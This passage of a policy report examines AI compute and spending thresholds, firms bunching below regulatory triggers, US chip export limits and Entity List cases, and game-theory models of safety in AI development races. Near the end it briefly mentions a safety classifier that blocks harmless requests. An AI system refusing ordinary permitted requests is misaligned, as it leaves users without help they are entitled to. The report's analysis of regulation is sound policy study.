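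California's law uses revenue to identify large companies, but the framework they must publish covers only their models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a capable small model can still fall outside it. Revenue is also a worse test than spending, because a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing might train the most capable model in the country without counting as a "large" developer.

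A spending test has its own accounting problems. A company could book research as product engineering, or get discounted computing from an investor and record only the price it paid. If it buys its own chips, the figure depends on whether the whole cost counts in the year of purchase or is spread over several years. A developer could also split its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion.

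Ball and Ramakrishnan address the last of these. They argue that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that a sham would be easy to spot with so few developers at the frontier. They are probably right. Their proposal would have accountants do the measuring instead of engineers, and governments have long experience of disputing companies' accounts. Heim and Koessler's point about self-defeating avoidance also applies here, since a firm that keeps its real research spending below the threshold will struggle to stay at the frontier.

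The proposal does much less about cheap models. If techniques spread until someone can train a model on a modest budget that helps build a biological weapon, the spending test will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer, though they suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still want a special regime for the biggest spenders because they expect new kinds of risk to tend to appear there first.

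### Bunching

Economists use the word *bunching* for the clustering of firms just below a threshold at which a duty begins. The best-known case is France, where many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without such laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, but in France there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above it. They fitted an economic model to this pattern and estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. The cost to the economy was about 3.4 percent of GDP in their main estimate, which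 assumes wages cannot fully adjust, and 1.3 percent if they can.

Some of the French bulge may come from firms underreporting their headcounts. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in a study for the national statistics office, found a much sharper break at 50 employees in the headcounts that firms gave the tax authorities than in payroll records. Some firms really did stay below 50, but others seem only to have reported that they did. A regulator that relies on firms' own counts can't tell the two groups apart.

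Mergers offer a closer comparison, because a company can change the terms of a deal more easily than the size of its workforce. US law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of mergers above a certain value. A change in the law raised that threshold to $50 million in 2001, several times the old figure, exempting many deals. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compares the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply. Larger deals showed no comparable rise, so the prospect of review had probably been deterring companies from buying their rivals.

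Wollmann studied the whole exempt range. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked at deals near the threshold and found about 40 percent more than expected just below it. The terms of those deals often gave the parties more room to assign a low value.

Whether developers try to avoid a trigger probably depends heavily on how burdensome the duty is. Publishing a framework is cheap compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few developers would weaken a model to escape California's law as it stands. A licence that could delay a release for months would give them a stronger reason to do so.

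Bunching among AI developers would also be hard to detect. The merger and labour studies had thousands of cases, but perhaps ten American firms work at the frontier. Any single model below the threshold could have an innocent explanation. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to OpenAI's shift towards reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to examine each case individually.

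### Four years of chip limits

Export limits on AI chips show how a firm with excellent engineers and a large market to protect responds to a threshold. In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on processing performance (roughly speed multiplied by the length of the numbers the chip handles) and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions.

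Nvidia announced a replacement for the Chinese market, the A800, within about a month. It had known about the coming restrictions since August, when it received one of the letters that preceded the general rule. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in 2023, calculated as fast as the newer H100 but exchanged data at less than half the rate. Both chips were legal and could train large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

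BIS closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule. It dropped the data rate from the test and used processing performance and *performance density*, which is performance divided by chip area. The density measure stopped manufacturers from selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. BIS also created a lower tier, starting at a processing performance of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, which required exporters to notify it before shipping to China.

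Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total processing performance of 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's, so the rule had succeeded in limiting processing performance. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for inference, when a model is answering questions. BIS had again measured the wrong thing, or at least too few things, just as inference was becoming more important.

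In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, nearly 18 months after the second rule and under a different administration. It did so with a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched the H20's memory or data-exchange speed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.

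The two revisions thus left gaps of about 12 and 18 months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows eightfold in 18 months. The delay would matter less for a rule on a slower technology. BIS had advantages over a legislature, since it could change the numbers itself and had only a few chipmakers to watch.

The government can also loosen the limits. In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. In January 2026 BIS adopted a rule under which it reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800. The new thresholds followed a decision about a particular product, so a general trigger can be fitted to one company's products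 as easily as a named restriction can.

### Keeping a trigger accurate

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. California's mechanism is weak because only the legislature can change the definitions, though from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to do so. New York's financial regulator, which oversees the RAISE Act, has broad rulemaking power, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new law. Faster updating gives officials more discretion, which makes the threshold less predictable for developers.

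Officials would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model will need less compute to train. Evidence that the models above the threshold are harmless is a reason to raise it. If both happened in the same year, no single number would be right, and the law would need a second test, such as measured capability or the number of users.

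Outside measurement is the remedy for the French problem of firms under-reporting their size. California's Department of Technology has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, though the law doesn't yet require outside verification. Cloud companies could check how much compute their customers use, but this works less well for developers that own their data centres. Auditors already do much of the checking of revenue and spending, which is an advantage of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach.

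An anti-avoidance clause lets officials look at the substance of an arrangement and not only its form. California and New York already have a modest version, which adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. New York dropped another such clause, on distillation, which now looks like a mistake because models improve partly by learning from one another. Under a broad clause, however, officials could treat an honestly built smaller model as an attempt to avoid the rules.

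An anti-avoidance clause also has to be enforced. Federal merger rules have long required companies to disregard any device adopted to avoid notification, yet Kepler, Naiker and Stewart still found a 40 percent excess of deals just below the threshold. The authorities rarely hear about such deals, so someone would have to look for them.

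## What sanctions and entity listings do to the named firm

Nvidia could respond to the chip limits by designing a new chip because the limits applied to products with certain specifications. A company on the Entity List can't avoid the licence requirement by redesigning a product, because the requirement applies to the company itself.

### What a listing blocks

A firm can meet the broad legal standard for a listing without doing anything wrong. Under the BIS regulation, a firm may pose a significant risk because of circumstances outside its control, such as a government repeatedly refusing to let American officials conduct an *end-use check*, an inspection to see where exported goods ended up.

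Once the committee lists a firm, a seller needs a licence to supply it with the items covered by its entry on the list. Many entries cover every item "subject to" the export regulations, which includes most American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some products made abroad. The rule applies whether the listed firm is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. The usual licence exceptions do not apply unless the entry grants them. Each entry also sets the policy for reviewing licence applications, which is often a "presumption of denial".

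A footnote to an Entity List entry can extend the restriction to more foreign-made goods. BIS wrote footnote 1 for the telecoms company Huawei, and footnote 4 concerns advanced computing. Both cover certain products that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. Without such a footnote, a listed firm may still be able to buy a chip made in Taiwan to a non-American design.

An entity listing does not freeze the firm's property or stop Americans from buying its products. For years it also didn't stop the firm from renting computers, because BIS did not count remote use as an export. That gap matters a great deal for AI developers, which can use chips without owning them.

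To request removal from the Entity List, a firm writes to the committee's chair and gives its reasons. BIS may, but need not, remove a firm that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. Removal requires a unanimous committee vote, so one department can keep a firm on the list. An older copy of *Procedure for requesting removal or modification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the written reply as final agency action, which means the firm cannot appeal further within the Commerce Department.

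### Measuring the damage

The best-known study of targeted sanctions is *Measuring Smartness* (Ahn and Ludema, 2017), a working paper for the US State Department. It examines the sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed on particular Russian companies and people after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The paper compares sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones, before and after the sanctions. On average, a sanctioned company lost about a third of its operating revenue, more than half of its asset value and about a third of its employees relative to its peers. The comparison with peers matters because the price of oil collapsed in the same year and hurt nearly everyone.

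The average effect hides differences between sanctioned firms. In *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), Ahn and Ludema modelled a government that can spend money to protect the companies it values most, and then looked for such protection in the data. Sanctioned firms that the Russian state regarded as strategic did better than other sanctioned firms, apparently because the state had shielded them, for example with contracts or capital. Officials who pick targets for their importance to a hostile government are therefore picking the firms it is most likely to rescue. That government still has to pay for the rescue, and this may be the main effect of the sanction.

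These sanctions were financial, and some froze assets, so the estimates are probably too high for a company on the Entity List, which can still borrow and sell.

Restrictions also hurt the named firm's suppliers. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, tracked American companies after BIS restricted exports to one of their Chinese customers. Over the following weeks, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to those of comparable firms, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

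The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted. A supplier may worry that an unlisted customer will be listed next, or that it will resell the goods to a listed one. The researchers found no sign that suppliers replaced the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Commercial caution therefore extends a listing's effects to firms it doesn't name. Similarly, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

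How losing supply affects a firm's research is harder to establish. The nearest large study, Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measures how far Chinese and American patents in each technical field build on one another. As the two countries' technologies separated, Chinese firms patented more, but their productivity and market value fell. This evidence is about technical fields, not listed firms. Patenting could rise while productivity and market value fell if companies spent research money reinventing things they used to buy, because a patent for a domestic substitute counts as much as one for something new.

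Studies that look only at listed firms also have a selection problem. BIS tends to list companies whose technology is advancing quickly, and these might have patented more anyway. Histories of individual companies help because they show the order of events.

### ZTE, 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which the government suspended $300 million. BIS also suspended a *denial order*, which bars a company from taking part in any American exports. Denial orders punish past violations and are harsher than a listing because there is ordinarily no licence to apply for.

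On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the order against ZTE for seven years, after finding that the company had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. Many of them had received their full bonuses. ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees, depended on American chips for its phones and network equipment. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had ceased.

Four days later, during US-China trade talks, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business because too many jobs in China had been lost. On 7 June Commerce announced a settlement that required ZTE to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a compliance team chosen by the US government for ten years. Senators tried to restore the ban through the annual defence bill, but Congress dropped the provision from the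 final text. BIS lifted the order on 13 July. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) that year and was profitable again in 2019.

The two sides settled in less than eight weeks. This was not obviously a failure, since BIS got more money and far more intrusive supervision than it had in 2017. But Trump had publicly tied a punishment for lying to export officials to jobs and trade, which gave other companies reason to think a penalty may be negotiable if their government has something to offer. The order was also so severe that it was hard to sustain, because it would probably have destroyed a large employer in a country with which the US was negotiating.

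### Huawei from 2019

The US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List in May 2019. It cited a federal indictment that accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran.

The listing alone did little to Huawei at first. The Commerce Department issued temporary licences for some transactions, and American companies found that they could legally keep supplying many goods made abroad. Huawei also built up stocks. It said it spent $18.7 billion with American suppliers in 2019, up from $11 billion the year before. Its revenue rose in both 2019 and 2020.

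In May and August 2020, BIS extended the listing's restrictions to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment or software, which included nearly every advanced chip in the world. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped shipping them in September. Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. It had briefly sold more smartphones than any other company in the spring of 2020, but it dropped out of the top five within about a year.

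Huawei also restructured by selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a company backed by the city of Shenzhen. Honor could then buy American chips again because it was no longer part of a company on the Entity List. BIS also approved many applications to supply Huawei itself. According to figures Congress released in 2021, BIS granted licences for $61 billion of sales to Huawei over about six months, although suppliers don't always use the full amount.

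Huawei took years to develop substitutes for the technology it had lost access to. Its research spending rose from about 102 billion yuan in 2018 to about 180 billion in 2024. It replaced Google's Android software with its own operating system. In August 2023 it released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that BIS had also listed. The processor was several years behind the best from Taiwan, but American officials had hoped to keep Huawei from obtaining even a chip of that level. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, though its profit margin was lower than in its best years. It now designs the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips.

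Huawei's history fits Ahn and Ludema's finding about strategic firms. It had Chinese state backing and a domestic market that preferred its products, and it had seen what happened to ZTE a year earlier. A smaller company would probably not have survived losing its main chip supplier.

Whether Huawei's listing worked depends on its aim. Huawei lost most of its foreign phone business and several years of progress in chips. But the listing also gave China's largest technology company a strong reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers and to improve their products, which it had no need to do while it could buy from American suppliers. Other Chinese companies on the list could then buy from Huawei.

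### Zhipu from 2025

On 15 January 2025, Commerce announced that it was adding ten companies in the Zhipu group, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, to the Entity List. BIS (2025) gave the same reason for all ten, that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* noted that Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the list. Commerce had listed older AI companies, such as SenseTime and iFlytek, in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

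MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage Zhipu's foreign partnerships and business confidence. According to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, Zhipu said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect.

Zhipu had reason to play down its listing, though any listed company would do so. The general chip limits already kept Nvidia's best products out of China. The listing added a licence requirement for weaker chips and other American supplies, so in practice it left Zhipu only slightly more restricted than other Chinese developers.

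Zhipu does not appear to have been crippled since then. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and in June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. James (2026), in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, reported that GLM-5.2 led the rankings of such models and ran on Huawei chips. Huawei, which is also under an entity listing, replaced part of what Zhipu had lost. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground*, found Zhipu closing the gap with American developers in models for cybersecurity, the capability that had led Commerce to act against Anthropic.

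The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Zhipu, that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), in November 2026. One of them said the model was delayed because American developers had become better at stopping distillation and because of new American limits on overseas computing, which could push the launch into 2027. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models three or four times its size.

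Those limits come from a general rule. BIS (2026) announced on 15 November that it was aligning controls on remote access to advanced chips with the controls on shipping them, so that Chinese companies could not get round the shipping controls by using data centres in third countries. If the rule can delay Zhipu's next model, the company was presumably still using such data centres 22 months after its listing. Moonshot, a Chinese rival that Commerce has not listed, expects similar harm. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

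This comparison is the best evidence on whether naming Zhipu mattered, and it suggests that the listing mattered less than the general rules. The evidence is thin because it rests on anonymous accounts of two companies that have an interest in explaining their delays, and because nobody knows what Zhipu would have released without the listing. The listing may also have driven away foreign customers and partners whom no account mentions.

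### Unlisted affiliates

For most of the Entity List's history, a listing covered only the legal entity named, so a separately registered subsidiary could still buy unless BIS listed it too. The January 2025 rule therefore had to name ten Zhipu companies, and a determined buyer could get around it by setting up another.

BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the stakes of several listed owners were added together. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* points out that the rule brought export controls into line with the Treasury's sanctions, which already had a 50 percent rule.

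Because of the change, BIS no longer had to find and list each subsidiary, but sellers had to trace the ownership of every foreign customer. In Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official, said companies would have to do this even if they had no dealings with China. She doubted whether smaller firms could cope. Kit Conklin, a former adviser to a House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it automatically caught companies that had broken export law for years.

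The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of the trade deal that followed Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as an exchange for Chinese concessions. According to Thomson Reuters, BIS estimated that it would receive about 245 fewer licence applications during the year. That seems very few for a rule that covered thousands of companies, probably because most exporters would have dropped an affected customer without applying.

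BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension, which was due to end on 9 November 2026, through 10 January 2027. For now, a listed developer's unlisted subsidiary can still buy American goods that don't need a licence for some other reason. The regulation lets BIS close this gap case by case by privately telling an exporter that a particular customer is acting as a front for a listed firm.

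S&P Global reported in July 2026 that Commerce had also added no names to the Entity List since October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the longest gap since 2008. The pause began around the time of the Busan meeting, so the trade truce is a likely explanation.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing capacity, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Reuters. BIS cited a significant risk that the firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*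 (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS listed the subsidiary but not Alibaba itself. The Affiliates Rule would not have extended the restrictions to Alibaba even if it had been in effect, because it applies to companies that listed firms own, not to the owners of listed firms.

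The Megaspeed case was also slow. US officials began investigating in 2024, and in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its own internal list of customers it would not supply. BIS listed it 17 months later. Pereira, in *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, also reports a dispute about whether the listing covers foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, observed that the entries lack the footnote that extends a ban to such goods. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, and a Commerce official said that existing rules already gave the agency authority over all AI chips shipped abroad. If that is right, the general chip rules block Megaspeed from buying foreign-made AI chips, as a footnote does for Huawei.

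### A developer restricted by its own government

BIS cannot add Anthropic or OpenAI to the Entity List, because it excluded US persons when it adopted the present broad standard in 2008. The listings of ZTE, Huawei and Zhipu restricted what those firms could buy, whereas the June 2026 order, a licence requirement sent by letter, restricted whom Anthropic could serve. Anthropic kept its chips, its American staff and its other models.

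In other respects a domestic developer is more exposed than Huawei was. Huawei could turn to a government that wanted it to survive, and Ahn and Ludema's results suggest that this help is worth a lot. An American developer under an American order can turn to the courts and Congress, which are slower. It also can't replace its own government as Huawei replaced TSMC, because its data centres, bank accounts and most of its employees are within reach of the same officials. ZTE in 2018 is a closer comparison. It could not continue without American permission and accepted supervision to get it. Anthropic's promises of early access and testing were much milder than ZTE's terms, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking the law.

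Moving abroad would not solve the problem. Sending a model's weights to a foreign country is an export, so the developer would need permission to take its main asset with it. A company that reincorporated abroad would also stop being a US person, which would make it eligible for the Entity List.

Its customers can leave much more easily. On 15 June 2026, the first trading day after the order against Anthropic, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 percent in Hong Kong. They were up 34 percent when the Chinese financial site 金融界 published *智谱一度飙升48%* (2026), which attributed the rise to an expectation that Chinese businesses would replace Claude with domestic models. Zhipu had just opened GLM-5.2 to all subscribers of its coding service.

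Part of the rise may have been a response to that launch, and share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. According to Axios, Anthropic had also announced in 2025 that it would cut ties with companies more than 50 percent owned by a Chinese parent, so many of the Chinese users who supposedly lost Claude in June should not have had it. The larger risk is probably with customers in allied countries, who had been using it legitimately and learned that they could lose access within hours. Anthropic's models came back after 18 days, too soon for most companies to switch suppliers, so a year-long restriction would be a proper test of whether customers leave.

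A researcher whose work an order has blocked can leave for a competitor in the same city, particularly if the order leaves that competitor free to build a similar model. Foreign employees have more reason to go, since the June order shut them out of their own company's models for two weeks. Investors can move their money at least as easily. American suppliers to restricted Chinese customers lost market value within weeks, although most of them made many other products. A developer with two or three main products, one of them under a licence requirement, would have less other revenue to rely on.

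## Effects on the race between developers

An order against one developer also changes how hard its rivals compete, which could improve or reduce safety. A developer that is well ahead has more time for testing, and an order that shrinks its lead may take that time away. But if the restricted developer was taking the biggest risks, slowing it down improves safety overall.

### A race with one winner

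*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

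A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Write Δ for the lead and s for the leader's safety level. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

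s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, the follower cuts its own precautions to get ahead, the leader reduces its precautions in response, and so on. This stops when the leader reaches Δ/e, because the follower no longer gains by overtaking. Since a safety level can't exceed 1, the leader ends up at min(1, Δ/e), the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the top two.

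For example, if e = 0.8 and the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The follower could overtake only with a safety level below 0.1, which would give it a payoff below 0.1. Letting the leader win gives the follower a payoff of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the follower does not try to overtake.

### Adding a safety minimum

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include a regulator. Suppose we add a government that requires a safety level of at least 0.6 and a rule that the leader wins any tie.

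If the rule applies only to the leader, the leader can't set its safety level below 0.6, and the follower can overtake with a safety level just under 0.2. Overtaking gives the follower a payoff of nearly 0.2, compared with 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for staying behind, so it overtakes. Although the government has demanded more caution, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 50 percent to just under 20 percent.

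If the rule applies only to the follower, the leader can choose complete safety. The follower would need a safety level below 0.6 to beat the leader, and the rule forbids that. Applying the rule to both teams gives the same result.

| Who must meet the 0.6 minimum | Who wins | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.5 |
| Leader only | Follower | Just under 0.2 |
| Follower only | Leader | 1.0 |
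| Both | Leader | 1.0 |

The effect also depends on how high the minimum is. A leader-only minimum of 0.5 or less changes nothing, because the leader already meets it. Just above 0.5, the follower overtakes and the winner's safety level drops to about 0.1. The winner's safety level then rises with the minimum, but doesn't get back to 0.5 until the minimum reaches 0.9. The most harmful leader-only rule is therefore one slightly stricter than the leader's existing safety level. By contrast, even a weak minimum on the follower helps. If the follower's safety level must be at least 0.3, the leader can raise its own to 0.7.

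Some restrictions slow a developer without making it more careful. In this model, such a restriction on the leader reduces its lead. If an order cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the order instead sets the follower back by 0.2, the leader's safety level rises to 0.75.

This is an argument for general triggers, even those that only one firm meets at first, because they would also bind a follower that overtook the leader. That advantage depends on timing, because testing a model against the threshold just before release is too late if developers take dangerous shortcuts during training.

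### Which assumptions matter

The calculation requires each team to know the other's capability. If teams don't know even their own, Armstrong and colleagues find that each chooses the same safety level, the smaller of 1 and μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. With two teams, e = 0.8 and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.625 and the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent. When capabilities are public, their formula gives an average chance of about 59 percent, because the leader can see when the race is close and lowers its safety level. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they can test each other's released models but not unreleased ones.

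The model also assumes a single winner. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI development do the same, although several advanced systems may coexist in the market. If coming second is still profitable, e is smaller and so is the danger. With e = 0.4 and the same lead of 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety, so a minimum safety level of 0.6 imposed on it alone does no harm.

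Finally, the argument requires that safety measures slow development. That is plausible for long evaluations that must finish before a training run continues. It is less obvious for Anthropic's new classifier, which the company trained in under three weeks and whose main drawback is that it annoys customers by blocking harmless requests. If a rule requires only safeguards of that kind, a follower that skimps on them gains customers but doesn't get much closer to a more powerful AI.

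### Sanctions on unsafe developers

In the model above, a rule binds particular teams whatever they do. Other researchers have modelled when to punish developers for cutting corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to simulate a population of developers who gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. Unsafe developers work v times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains.

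When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p. If everyone is unsafe, developers earn v(1 − p) times as much per unit of time as they would if everyone were safe, so safety is better for the group when p > 1 − 1/v. But a safe developer gets half the prize on average against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one, in each case v times as fast and with probability 1 − p. Safety spreads only if the safe developer's total across the two kinds of rival is larger, which requires 1/2 > (3/2) × v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

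If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that developers choose safety without a regulator. Below 0.33, the group does better by taking the risk, so enforcing safety reduces welfare. Regulation helps in the wide range between them, where everyone would prefer a safe race but developers cut corners anyway. Han and colleagues find that when the prize is far away, encouraging risk is sometimes justified.

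Later work by the same group, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), found that punishing unsafe developers can slow them but also reduce innovation, whereas rewarding safe developers sometimes brings both speed and safety. The group's *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing unsafe developers unconditionally can lower welfare in a short race.

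"Innovation" may be too positive a name for the low-risk zone when the setback is a catastrophe. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when participants share the setback, but they measure welfare only among those in the race, which leaves out most of the people a disaster would hurt. For this report, it matters more that their regulator punishes conduct and therefore needs to know which developers cut corners. An order that only identifies the leader doesn't provide that information.

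There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the participant's own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, neither raising the cap from 60 to 90 percent nor participants' taste for risk made a significant difference to their choices.

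They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. People were clearly more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to play unsafe more often, but that result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. If developers behave similarly, restraining a reckless developer removes one reason for its rivals to neglect safety, but restrictions that erase a careful developer's lead may make it less careful.

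### Do rivals slow down too?

In the Armstrong model, the follower races harder when a rule holds the leader back. Other recent models leave room for the follower to ease off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that adding firms increases both speed and danger. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, competitors should respond to one company's credible commitment to caution by slowing down as well. A government order is credible, so a restriction on a named company could in principle serve as that commitment. However, it would have to make the company slower and safer for a long time, and rivals would have to expect it to last.

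Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied a similar question numerically, using a borrowed scenario in which three laboratories each devote half their computing to research and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three accepted the research limit that is best for them jointly, the risk would fall to about 6 percent. If only one did, its rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk would fall to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the benefit of the common rule.

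Most of this gain doesn't depend on what the rivals do. By Gan's formula, removing nearly all of one laboratory's danger would lower the risk to about 61 percent even if the others carried on as before. His result has the opposite sign from the worked example above because he adds up the danger from every laboratory's research, whereas Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's. Slowing one firm removes some danger in Gan's model, but in theirs it may only change who wins.

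The rivals' reaction is also sensitive to the size of the prize for winning. In response to a small act of restraint, they slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory would keep anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between the two. His numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast, but a common rule ranks above a rule for one firm whichever way the rivals move.

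A rule that applies to every developer still has to limit the right thing. When every laboratory in Gan's model had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, the laboratories raised the share for research to 75 percent by giving customers less, and the risk fell only to 54 percent. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

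Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two firms would slow down without a regulator. It assumes that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race. If the danger is high, the leader pauses until the follower catches up, and then they advance together at the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium.

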